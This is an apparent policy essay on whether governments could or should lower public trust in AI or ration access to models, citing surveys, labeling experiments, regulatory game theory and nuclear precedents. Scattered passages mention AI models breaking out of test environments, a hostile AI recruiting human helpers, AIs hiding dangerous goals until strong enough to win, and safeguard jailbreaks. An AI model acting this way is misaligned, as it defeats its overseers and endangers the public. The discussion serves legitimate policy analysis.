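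Certification generally raises trust. Schneier points out that diners don't know a restaurant's cooks but trust the health codes that the cooks work under. A certificate for an AI would likewise give people a reason to trust a system they can't check themselves. A government that wanted people to trust AI less could refuse to issue certificates, but this would affect only people who looked for one.

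Courts control authorisation unusually well, because a filing or piece of evidence counts in a case only if the judge accepts it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In August 2025, the federal judiciary asked for public comment on a proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert testimony. Such rules govern how AI output can be used in a trial, but they don't stop a lawyer from asking a model for ideas, and a judge has little chance of detecting a juror who consults one at home.

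### Do people use AI less when they trust it less?

A government that lowered public trust in AI might not reduce reliance on it, because reliance does not seem to follow trust closely. The largest survey to measure both, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In 17 countries where the researchers had asked similar questions before the release of ChatGPT, people had become less trusting and more worried as they used AI more.

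The survey ended in January 2025, so its percentages are probably out of date. The gap between trust and use also makes some sense, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening can sensibly distrust it on anything important. A better measure of reliance is whether people check the AI's answers, and about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

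Americans' trust in AI has fallen without any government campaign to lower it. Defense One's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem* reports a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which trust dropped from 50% in 2019 to 35%. Among Democrats, 38% trusted AI, compared with 25% of independents and 24% of Republicans. Chatbots became a mass product over the same period. The 35% can't be compared with the Melbourne researchers' 46%, because the two surveys asked different questions. An official who wanted to ration trust would face the same problem, because trust has no standard unit like the arithmetic operation used to measure compute.

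Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's work with government, told Defense One that trust in AI was in the high 70s in China, which screens and registers AI services much more strictly than the United States does. The two countries differ in many other ways, and Mulligan was arguing for wider adoption of AI. But her figure is at least a reason not to assume that tight state control makes people trust AI less, and such control may reassure them.

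### Can a warning or label change what people believe?

Surveys can't show what would happen if a government tried to lower trust deliberately. Experiments on labels come closer, since a law can require a label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, another saw a label saying that a human policy expert did, and a third saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

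Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made only a 0.11-point difference compared with no label (plausible range -1.73 to 1.96). Support rose 1.04 points less among participants who saw the AI label than among those who saw the human label, a gap that could easily be chance. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the small differences can't be explained by people ignoring it. Older people were a partial exception, gaining about three points less with the AI label than with the human label.

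Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, and their label, "expert AI model," was flattering. A blunter label might have had a larger effect. They designed the study to detect a difference of about three points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

A newer experiment used conversations with a chatbot instead of a single message and got much the same result. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by 12.6 points when the chatbot had no label and 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. The researchers could rule out the label having an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. General disclaimers may do little better. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study with 378 responses, found that people generally considered advice credible whichever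 disclaimer they saw, and that their trust in it averaged 3.94 out of 5.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. The experiments measured trust in the people and organisations that admitted to using AI, not trust in what the AI wrote. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which readers thought writers who used AI were less qualified, but did not trust the quality of the text any less.

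Results also depend on what researchers ask. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. People can rate a source poorly and still change their minds because of it, so experiments that measure changes of opinion better show how a label affects influence.

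Labels can also misdirect trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims that used those images, but also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more receptive to false claims with human-made ones. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that when only some items carry warnings, people find the rest more credible, even after hearing the labelling policy explained. If a government put warnings only on the models it regulated, some people might conclude that an unlabelled foreign model was safer.

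Specific information seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* found that people were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people's beliefs shifted less when an interface exposed an agent's manipulative tactics, and they rated the agent's advice lower than even people who learned of the manipulation afterwards. These disclosures gave users a good reason to doubt a particular system. A government could require more of them, but only where it had found something to disclose. It could not use them to lower trust in an honest and accurate model without misleading people.

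### Is it enough to control institutions?

A defender of rationing could give up trying to control what people believe about AI and ask the state to control only what institutions do with it. Hospitals, banks, courts and power companies make many of the decisions that could do harm on a large scale. They are far easier to regulate than private individuals, because they hold licences, keep records and worry about lawsuits. If the law forbids them to act on a model's output without human approval, public opinion about the model matters much less.

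This is the best version of the argument, but human approval is a weaker check than it sounds. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without a model's help in 736 responses to medical cases. Physicians who were right on their own kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong. This fell to 35% when the model cited a source that the physician thought supported its answer, and rose to 92% when it didn't. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more likely to think the source supported it.

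At the overall rate, one reviewer would let about 35% of such errors through. Two independent reviewers, as in the first stage of Nolla's pilot, would let through about 13%. The true figure for two reviewers would probably be higher, because a plausible explanation that misleads one doctor may well mislead another. On the other hand, acne is simpler than many medical cases, and Utah's physicians know that their job is to catch mistakes.

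Staff may also rely on AI without telling anyone. More than half of the employees in the Melbourne and KPMG study said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. A bank can comply with a rule that a human must make every lending decision while its loan officers paste each application into a chatbot. Officials would see a human signature on every decision and would have to audit how people worked to discover the use of AI.

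Controls on how institutions rely on AI help prevent mistakes by hospitals and banks. They do much less to prevent harms that don't pass through a regulated institution, such as deliberate attacks or chatbots shifting voters' opinions in individual conversations.

The comparison with compute holds fairly well for authorisation. Sastry and colleagues value chips partly because governments can use them to see what developers are doing and to enforce rules, and a legal permission serves both purposes too. In some ways a permission is easier to control than a chip, because nobody can smuggle it across a border and a state can cancel it overnight. But refusing authorisation doesn't stop a model from working, whereas refusing a developer chips stops them from training one. Like refusing someone a driving licence, it depends on people obeying the law or fearing the penalty.

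The remaining argument supports professional licensing, which states used long before AI, and it doesn't depend on treating trust as a resource. Licensing also has a gap when it comes to the largest institution, the government itself. A state can stop a clinic from relying on a chatbot, but when its own army or welfare office wants to do so, the government is both the applicant and the licensing authority. The proposal to make the president seek Congress's approval for high-risk uses would address this by giving the decision to a separate branch.

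## Would less public trust in AI make a catastrophe less likely?

A government can't ration trust as it rations chips, but it might still push trust down, for example by repeatedly warning the public about AI. This would make a catastrophe less likely only if four premises hold:

1. AI gains money and influence when people rely on it.
2. People who distrust AI rely on it less.
3. Less reliance slows dangerous development, or denies a hostile AI the means to do harm.
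4. A government can lower trust without doing greater harm.

Several writers defend parts of this argument, but those who hope for public hostility to AI mostly don't ask a government to create it.

### Would distrust slow development?

The first premise is mostly sound. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, point out that highly capable models need enormous investments, which will stop unless investors expect a profit. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, suggest that an AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which could bring a dangerous one sooner. These are philosophers' arguments, not measurements of investment, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. The premise is weaker on influence, because some agents can act without persuading anyone.

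The second premise is weaker. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) puts that majority at 64%. Yet *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Americans were using AI more than ever.

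People might have used AI even more if they had liked it better, so these polls don't prove that distrust has no effect. Someone can also worry about jobs or the pace of change and still think a chatbot's answers are good. But a government that wanted to reduce reliance on AI would have to make people far more hostile to it than they are, or hostile in a different way, such as by doubting its answers. Experiments with labels and general warnings suggest that it would struggle to do either.

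Even if a campaign did reduce use, development might not slow by much. On the rough estimates given earlier, a developer that lost a quarter of its sales would have to delay its next training run by only weeks. A collapse in public trust would also share a problem that Sterri and Skjelbred see in a ban on deployment. Investors could keep funding research while they waited for trust to recover. More capable models would then reach the public all at once, without the gradual testing that comes with ordinary use.

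The third premise seems more plausible if a hostile AI needs human help, perhaps to connect it to a network or ignore an alarm. A suspicious person is less likely to help, but the AI may need only one helper. If it can approach 1,000 employees, each with a 1% chance of giving in, it will almost certainly succeed with at least one. If a campaign halves each person's chance to 0.5%, the AI still has a 99% chance of finding a helper. A developer would do better to require several well-trained people to approve anything dangerous than to rely on a suspicious public.

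### A moral backlash against AI companies

Hostility to AI might reduce the risk of catastrophe more through social pressure and politics than through lost sales. In 2023, an evolutionary psychologist predicted that AI would provoke a moral backlash strong enough to delay artificial general intelligence. He expected the main triggers to be job losses, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence by people who misuse AI.

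In his account, much of the public comes to see AI research as evil. Researchers leave for other well-paid work in computing, and investors avoid AI companies as many already avoid tobacco and weapons. Lawyers, banks and suppliers of computing hardware then turn the companies away to protect their reputations.

He expects governments to act last, because he thinks they find it much easier to agree on a ban once the public already condemns something, as with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. In making this prediction, he took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but he expected to argue later that one might reduce the risk of extinction faster than formal regulation would.

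Moral stigma against AI is different from distrust of it. A worker who loses her job to an AI may hate it because her employer trusts it. Widespread job losses would come only after companies had started to rely heavily on AI, so a campaign that succeeded in lowering reliance would remove one of the main causes of this backlash.

Critics doubted that outrage would lead to a ban. One noted that the same reasoning about sex would have predicted bans on the internet and video games. Another expected the outrage to come from misuse of fairly narrow systems, which don't pose most of the danger. The second objection seems more serious, because a government can respond to anger about deepfakes by outlawing them without restricting frontier research.

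### Would safer AI make people complacent?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, give a reason to worry about trust that a developer has earned. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AIs have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
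- People can reliably detect and disable the AIs that do have such goals.

They think a ban is unlikely while people disagree about the danger and each developer gains by continuing. An accident could change that by convincing people of the danger and giving governments an obvious point to agree on. In their "Crucial Scenario", an AI in 2030 could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts development. Ten years later, a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

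They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden drawback, because each prevented accident may make a ban less likely. They want safety advocates to put more effort into "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or near-accident into a ban, though they don't say that people should let every accident happen. They also suggest that people who take this idea seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licences before release. On that view, licensing could be counterproductive if it worked well enough to keep the public calm.

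Their own method of estimating the risk shows how easily the benefit of this trade could be lost. If each of the four routes has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that AI destroys humanity is 6.25%. If a policy of preventing fewer accidents raises the chance of a ban to 60%, the risk falls to 5%. But if the same policy also weakens the tools for detecting dangerous AIs, cutting those tools' chance of working to 40%, the risk rises back to 6%. Most of the benefit is then gone, and people have also suffered the accidents.

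Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a ban. A company can describe a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one may come too late. The most dangerous AIs might also behave well until they are strong enough to win, in which case there would be no warning.

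Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about rapid job losses instead. Unions have members in many industries and could demand an international ban on frontier research. They therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income. They admit that the resulting unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities, and could bring authoritarian governments to power. They also admit that the plan might undermine itself if the public learned of it.

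In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they support using accidents but not causing them. They know of no good example of labour unrest that led to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to ban.

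Both sides want states to impose a ban eventually, but neither asks them to run a campaign against trusting AI. The events of 2026 fit the more cautious parts of both positions. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident can promote a ban only if an AI clearly caused it. That condition was met in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the harm was limited, and better isolation of the tests looked like a remedy. OpenAI paused some of its training, but nobody banned the research.

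### What distrust of nuclear power stopped

Cappelen and colleagues cite nuclear accidents as evidence that a frightened public can hold back a technology. They say nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which injured no one. This is true only in a narrow sense, because an existing plant in Georgia opened two new reactors in 2023 and 2024. Utilities had also started cancelling orders before 1979, largely because of cost, so distrust wasn't the only reason construction declined.

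Fukushima is a clearer test. In March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of a Japanese nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. By May 2012, Japan had taken all its reactors offline. Two ran again for about a year, but no others restarted until August 2015. Germany's government had extended its deadline for giving up nuclear power shortly before the accident, and it reversed that decision because of Fukushima. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023.

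Public distrust can therefore help to stop a large and profitable industry quickly, even in rich countries that depend on it. A supporter of lowering trust in AI could fairly say that few experts in 2010 would have predicted that Japan would have no nuclear power two years later.

After shutting down nuclear reactors, Japan burned more imported fossil fuel and its electricity prices rose. Germany replaced much of its lost nuclear power with coal and imports. Economists have put the cost of the German closures at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by fossil-fuel air pollution. The public had good reason to fear a meltdown but paid much less attention to the dangers of the fuels that replaced nuclear power. People who gave up a closely supervised AI might likewise turn to a less safe one, such as an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

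Public distrust of nuclear power in some countries also didn't stop others from building reactors. China paused approvals for new reactors after Fukushima, then resumed them and went on to build more than any other country. The accident hardly affected nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state gave up its arsenal because of it, and North Korea tested four more bombs between 2013 and 2017. A weapons programme doesn't depend on sales to the public, and neither does an AI model that a company uses only for its own research.

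An unhappy public can also stop a reactor much more easily than an AI model. A reactor is large, stays in one place and can't run without a licence, so opponents can press the authorities to close it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a data centre. If distrust led local governments to refuse permits for data centres, the resulting limit on compute could slow training as well as use, but people could keep asking chatbots for advice in the meantime.

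### What a government would lose by exaggerating

The nuclear closures followed a real accident. A government that wanted to lower trust in AI before an accident would have to rely on warnings, and would be tempted to overstate the danger. Overstating it could damage the credibility the government needs in an emergency.

Suppose one AI model in ten is dangerous. If the regulator warns about all ten instead of just that one, people won't know which to avoid. Most of them will use one of the ten, find that nothing goes wrong, and take the next warning less seriously, even if it's about a model that helps people make weapons or an agent that its operators can't stop.

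General distrust would also lead people to ignore good advice from AI. If the maintainers of curl had ignored every AI report of a flaw, for example, they would have avoided 19 false alarms but missed the other 15 reports. In an epidemic, people could similarly ignore an AI that correctly told them their symptoms were unusual.

An honest government can still warn people about faults it has found in a particular AI product. The fourth premise therefore holds for accurate warnings about specific products, but these warnings would reduce trust in AI as a whole only if most AI products deserved less trust.

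### Schneier's case for making trust deserved

Schneier gives governments nearly the opposite task. He says a government succeeds to the extent that it improves the overall trust in society, but he wants more of only one kind, which he calls "social trust". This is the confidence that a stranger or a company will behave predictably, and it rests mainly on laws and security technology. The other kind, "interpersonal trust", is what people feel towards a friend whose intentions they know.

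Schneier fears that because an AI talks like a person, people will treat it as a friend when it is a service that a company runs for profit. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid it to. Schneier calls such systems "double agents". He would welcome less of this kind of interpersonal trust in AI, so he partly agrees with those who want to lower trust, but he would also give people grounds for relying on the service.

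He asks for a good deal of state action:

- Laws would require companies to disclose when they use AI, how they train it and what biases it has.
- Safety laws would say when an AI may affect the physical world, with penalties large enough to change companies' behaviour.
- Companies that handle intimate data would owe their users duties of loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer.
- Universities, charities or governments would build public models under political control, as an alternative to corporate ones.

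All of these rules would bind people and companies, because Schneier thinks a human is always responsible for what an AI does. He adds that this may not be true forever, which matters for catastrophic risk. In 2023, he called the fear of an AI that harms humanity in pursuit of its own goal "weird", and thought people should worry more about the corporations in charge. His measures suit a company that could make its AI safe but prefers not to pay for it. If a company doesn't know how to control a powerful model, a penalty can't make the model trustworthy, although it might deter the company from building it.

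### Why it matters which regulators people trust

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical game to study when safe AI and public trust can develop together. The game has three groups of players. Users either trust and adopt an AI or refuse it. Developers either pay extra to make their AI safe or release an unsafe one. Regulators either pay to enforce the rules properly or don't. Players tend to copy whoever in their own group is doing better, so successful choices spread.

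A user gains 4 points from adopting a safe AI and nothing from refusing. An unsafe AI gives the user some fraction of the 4 points, and the fraction can be negative. If it is −1, for example, the user loses 4 points, so adopting an AI is worthwhile on average only when more than half of developers make safe ones. A developer earns 4 points when a user adopts its product. It loses 0.5 points if it makes the product safe, and 1.5 points if it makes an unsafe one and the regulator enforces the rules. This fine is large enough to make safety the better choice for developers, provided that most users adopt AI and most regulators enforce the rules.

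The difficulty is that regulators in the game receive 4 points whenever a user adopts an AI, whether or not they enforced any rules. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which has language models play a version of the game, explains that this payment could come from taxes on AI sales. Enforcing the rules lowers a regulator's score by 0.5, so a regulator always does better by not enforcing them. Developers then have no reason to make their AI safe. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, everyone adopts it anyway. If it does more harm than good, nobody adopts AI, but developers and regulators continue to neglect safety.

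General distrust produces that last outcome in the game. It protects users, who score zero instead of losing points, but it gives nobody a reason to build safe AI. An unused AI is also harmless in the game, whereas a real developer could still lose control of an unsafe model before release, so general distrust is probably worse than it appears from the scores.

Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. In one, the government pays regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers. In the other, users can see each regulator's record and adopt an AI only if its regulator does the job properly. The table uses their formulas and numbers to show how much a regulator gains or loses by enforcing the rules once all users are willing to adopt AI and all developers are making it safe.

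| Arrangement | Enforcement costs 0.5 | Enforcement costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't tell regulators apart | −0.5 | −5 |
| Government pays a bonus for catching unsafe developers | −0.5 | −5 |
| Users adopt AI only under a good regulator | +3.5 | −1 |

The bonus fails at this point because no unsafe developers are left to catch. Regulators stop enforcing, unsafe developers return, and the cycle can start again. Discerning users solve the problem because a careless regulator loses them and the 4 points they bring. Users' ability to tell good regulators from bad ones therefore matters more in the game than their overall trust in AI. Users who trust everyone reward carelessness, while a careful regulator does no better than a careless one if users trust no one.

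Discerning users don't help when enforcement costs more than a regulator can earn from their trust, as in the table's last column. Their discernment can even leave people worse off when unsafe AI would still have been useful, because users wait for an approval that no regulator can afford to give. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build their own capacity to test AI and subsidise good evaluators.

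The result depends heavily on the assumption that regulators need people to use AI. If a regulator's budget didn't depend on adoption, it would lose nothing when people stopped using AI, so they couldn't discipline it by leaving. An agency funded by a legislature may be close to that position, unless voters punish politicians for its failures. The game also leaves out the race between developers and the possibility that they will move to a country with weaker rules. Alalawi and colleagues say researchers should still test its predictions against real behaviour.

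Ordinary users can't investigate a regulator themselves. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) extends the game-theoretic model to include journalists and other commentators, who can inform users and monitor regulators. But the US framework is secret, so they have little to report about it.

A later version of the game, in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), measures trust by how rarely a user checks. The same user and developer meet repeatedly, and each check has a small cost. Over ten rounds, an unsafe developer can sell ten times to a user who never checks, but only once to a user who checks and leaves. Bashir and colleagues find that safe AI becomes widely used only if the penalty for unsafe AI is larger than the cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. A government could make checking easier by publishing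 its test results in a form people can understand. Some users would then trust AI less and others more, depending on what the tests found.

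## What dangers does government control of access create?

A government that decides who may use an AI model gains power over everyone who wants it, whereas publishing honest test results helps people decide which AI to use. Critics fear that officials will use this power against opponents, favour large companies, shut out independent researchers, push foreign customers towards less careful suppliers, and exempt their own armies and intelligence services. Most of the evidence comes from a few months of American practice, so it is more useful for understanding how these abuses could happen than for estimating how often they would.

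### Power over rivals, critics and citizens

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, warned early that restricting access would concentrate power. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool, such as a pen or a computer, will never do harm. A regulator who wants that guarantee for an AI model has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service built on it. The few who have the full model can extend their lead by retraining it, studying its inner workings and using it to build a better one. If most information passes through the model, they can also influence what everyone else believes. Howard thought a board that licensed frontier models might become the most powerful group in the world.

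Howard would regulate risky uses, such as medical ones, and leave the models open, because he expects most people to use them to create and protect. Relying on those people works better against hacking, where each defender can repair their own software, than against a pandemic, which one attacker can start. Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a model can do harm before it reaches a customer.

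Howard worried mostly about companies, but a government that controls access has similar power and can use it quietly. Officials can delay a release without refusing it. Leicht expects them to drag out the tests and return calls on Monday instead of Friday. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It also fears that officials could make a release depend on the model's political outputs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) raises the same concern, although it welcomed the June executive order. The James Madison Institute adds that the next administration inherits control over access even if it was created with good intentions.

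The election example is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that officials used the partner list against a political opponent. The closest evidence is the August ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, but that case concerned contracts, not access to models. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the June shutdown was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. That uncertainty is also harmful, because companies may mistake an honest safety decision for punishment and try to please officials instead of fixing the fault.

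Defenders of government control can reply that somebody will control access anyway. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* points out that Anthropic's researchers use Fable and Mythos to automate much of their work on new models, while the company blocks outsiders from using Fable for the same purpose. The article expresses unease about a private company having so much control, and notes that sincere caution and a grab for power can look identical. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, which is a good reason to prefer officials to executives, but only if voters and judges can find out what the officials did.

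### Is this just one more ban?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international ban on building superintelligent AI. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, they respond to the objection that a ban would make states too powerful. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so one more ban would be "a drop in the bucket". They also argue that it need not intrude much on ordinary life, because building a leading AI still takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They warn that this could change within ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving.

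Their reply is fairly convincing for the ban they propose, but it doesn't cover selective access. They explain in a footnote that the ban would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so neither a ruling party nor its opponents would have it. An access rule, however, gives the state and its chosen partners power because they hold something that everyone else lacks.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite, is an example of selective access because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and asks the other members to do without them. The treaty did not make those five states totalitarian, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but it helped preserve those states' advantage over other countries. Nuclear material is also easier than AI to control without watching the public. Inspectors can follow uranium to a power station and ignore the millions of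 people who use the electricity, whereas an access rule for AI applies to its users.

The power a government gains by restricting access to AI depends on what it withholds. Few political parties or newspapers need help with dangerous virology, so a government that blocks answers about it gains little power over them. A general-purpose model can help with research, legal work, software and campaigning, so a government that withholds the whole model gains an advantage over nearly everybody.

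Leicht thinks this advantage could last. States have taken control of tanks, missiles and other powerful technologies, and he expects them to do the same with AI. A government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips, watch rival developers and widen its lead, which would make its control harder to challenge. He would accept a good deal more misuse in return for wider access. But he considers the national security risks real and the case for control too strong to defeat, so he looks for ways to divide that power rather than prevent it. Open-weight developers have been closing the gap so far, and his forecast depends on them stopping.

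### Large companies and political friends

Secret rules favor developers who can ask the people who wrote them. Reddy, writing from India, observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the June executive order's test is classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

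Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes how government control of access can suit both the White House and the leading AI developers. The White House gets a chokepoint where it can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules, while the developers get a say in those rules and government protection from competitors. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have a model before the public does. Within a day, the law firm A&O Shearman was urging companies to approach agencies early and position themselves for selection.

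Smaller companies had less chance to do so. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relays a Semafor report that officials generally left out small and open-source developers when they previewed the finished framework. The left-right coalition that asked for the framework's publication warns that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

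Even fair rules can favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a review cost $5 million in staff and secure facilities, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million a year and half of revenue for one earning $10 million.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, expects organised interests to distort even a well-designed law. His example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which American environmentalists won in 1970. He says it now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail, so it obstructs some of the projects environmentalists want most. He argues that AI safety advocates should not expect to keep control of a permit system any better than environmentalists kept control of this law.

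Some of the favouritism in 2026 has innocent explanations. A programme that protects banks and power grids will admit many large companies, because such companies run them. Few small companies build frontier models, so most would never face the review. The framework also excludes open-weight models. The coalition accepts that parts of the framework may need to stay secret.

The largest developers also lose money when a review delays a release. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says a new model earns back its cost in the few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasted four months, a month's delay would use up a quarter of it. Large developers may therefore prefer a review they can influence to one they can't, and no review to either. None of this justifies keeping the criteria for choosing partners secret, because knowing that it must run a hospital or maintain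 widely used software doesn't help a company cheat.

### Researchers and defenders left outside

A restriction aimed at attackers can also shut out outsiders who would have found a model's faults or used it to repair software. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders condemned the government's order as a blow to American defences, according to parsers.vc's *US Government Blocks Advanced AI* (2026), an unsigned news summary.

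The number of testers matters because each may try something the others miss. If each independent group had a 5% chance of finding a particular serious flaw, at least one of ten groups would find it 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would find it more than 99% of the time. Real groups share methods, so the gain would be smaller. Amazon's researchers found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that had survived official testing. But Amazon is a large company that might well have had early access under any scheme, so this example supports having many testers more than it supports open access.

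Letting only cleared staff use a model also shuts out independent researchers who could check the government's claims about it. After the Hugging Face breach, two independent AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and METR, were given the job of examining what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht says many people would have felt much worse about an ill-equipped and overconfident intelligence agency doing it. Without access to a model, independent researchers can't repeat an official test or dispute its result, so a government could exaggerate a danger to justify its control, or play one down because it wanted to use the model.

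Supporters of restrictions can answer that a small group with deep access may find more flaws than a large public with shallow access. Transformer reports that researchers at Britain's AISI got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours and came close to a universal jailbreak within days. Public access also lets in attackers, who have no reason to report what they find. A rule could preserve most outside scrutiny by admitting qualified researchers from the start. But those researchers would depend on the gatekeeper for access and might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed it.

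### Foreign customers and allied governments

The June letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, so it applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence service. Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that it arrived as the G7 countries were about to meet. Foreign customers learned that one official in Washington could cut them off on a Friday evening, and could do so again.

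Governments that depend on American models now have more reason to want their own. Reddy thinks gated access strengthens the case for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to run important AI systems without another state's permission. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Ball points out that investors are funding data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI worldwide, rather than only to about a hundred approved firms.

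Losing customers hurts providers commercially and can also increase catastrophic risk. A foreign company that moves to an open-weight model is no longer subject to the provider's filters and monitoring. A state that builds its own frontier model adds another developer to the race and another set of weights that could be stolen. That state may also be slower to join an agreement with a country that has cut off its access without warning.

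These are forecasts rather than counts of customers who have left. Switching is expensive, and buyers who distrust the US government may distrust China's more. Allies also want to keep hacking tools from criminals and hostile states, and some have had privileged access. In April, Axios reported that British counterparts of the NSA said they had access to Mythos through AISI. Allied governments may therefore object more to getting no advance notice of restrictions than to the restrictions themselves.

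### One rule for the public, another for the state

Tabarrok's main argument is that politicians' incentives will lead them to neglect the risk of a global catastrophe. Most victims would live outside any one country, and many might die after the next election, while a stronger army benefits politicians much more directly. He cites nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons while holding back civilian power. Regulating private AI could likewise slow useful products while military AI, surveillance and propaganda advance.

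Events in the United States in June 2026 gave him some evidence. On 5 June, three days after the executive order on reviewing new models, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". A week later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access. According to Axios, the NSA had been using Mythos since at least April, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) relays a report that the agency was using the model for cyberattacks, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

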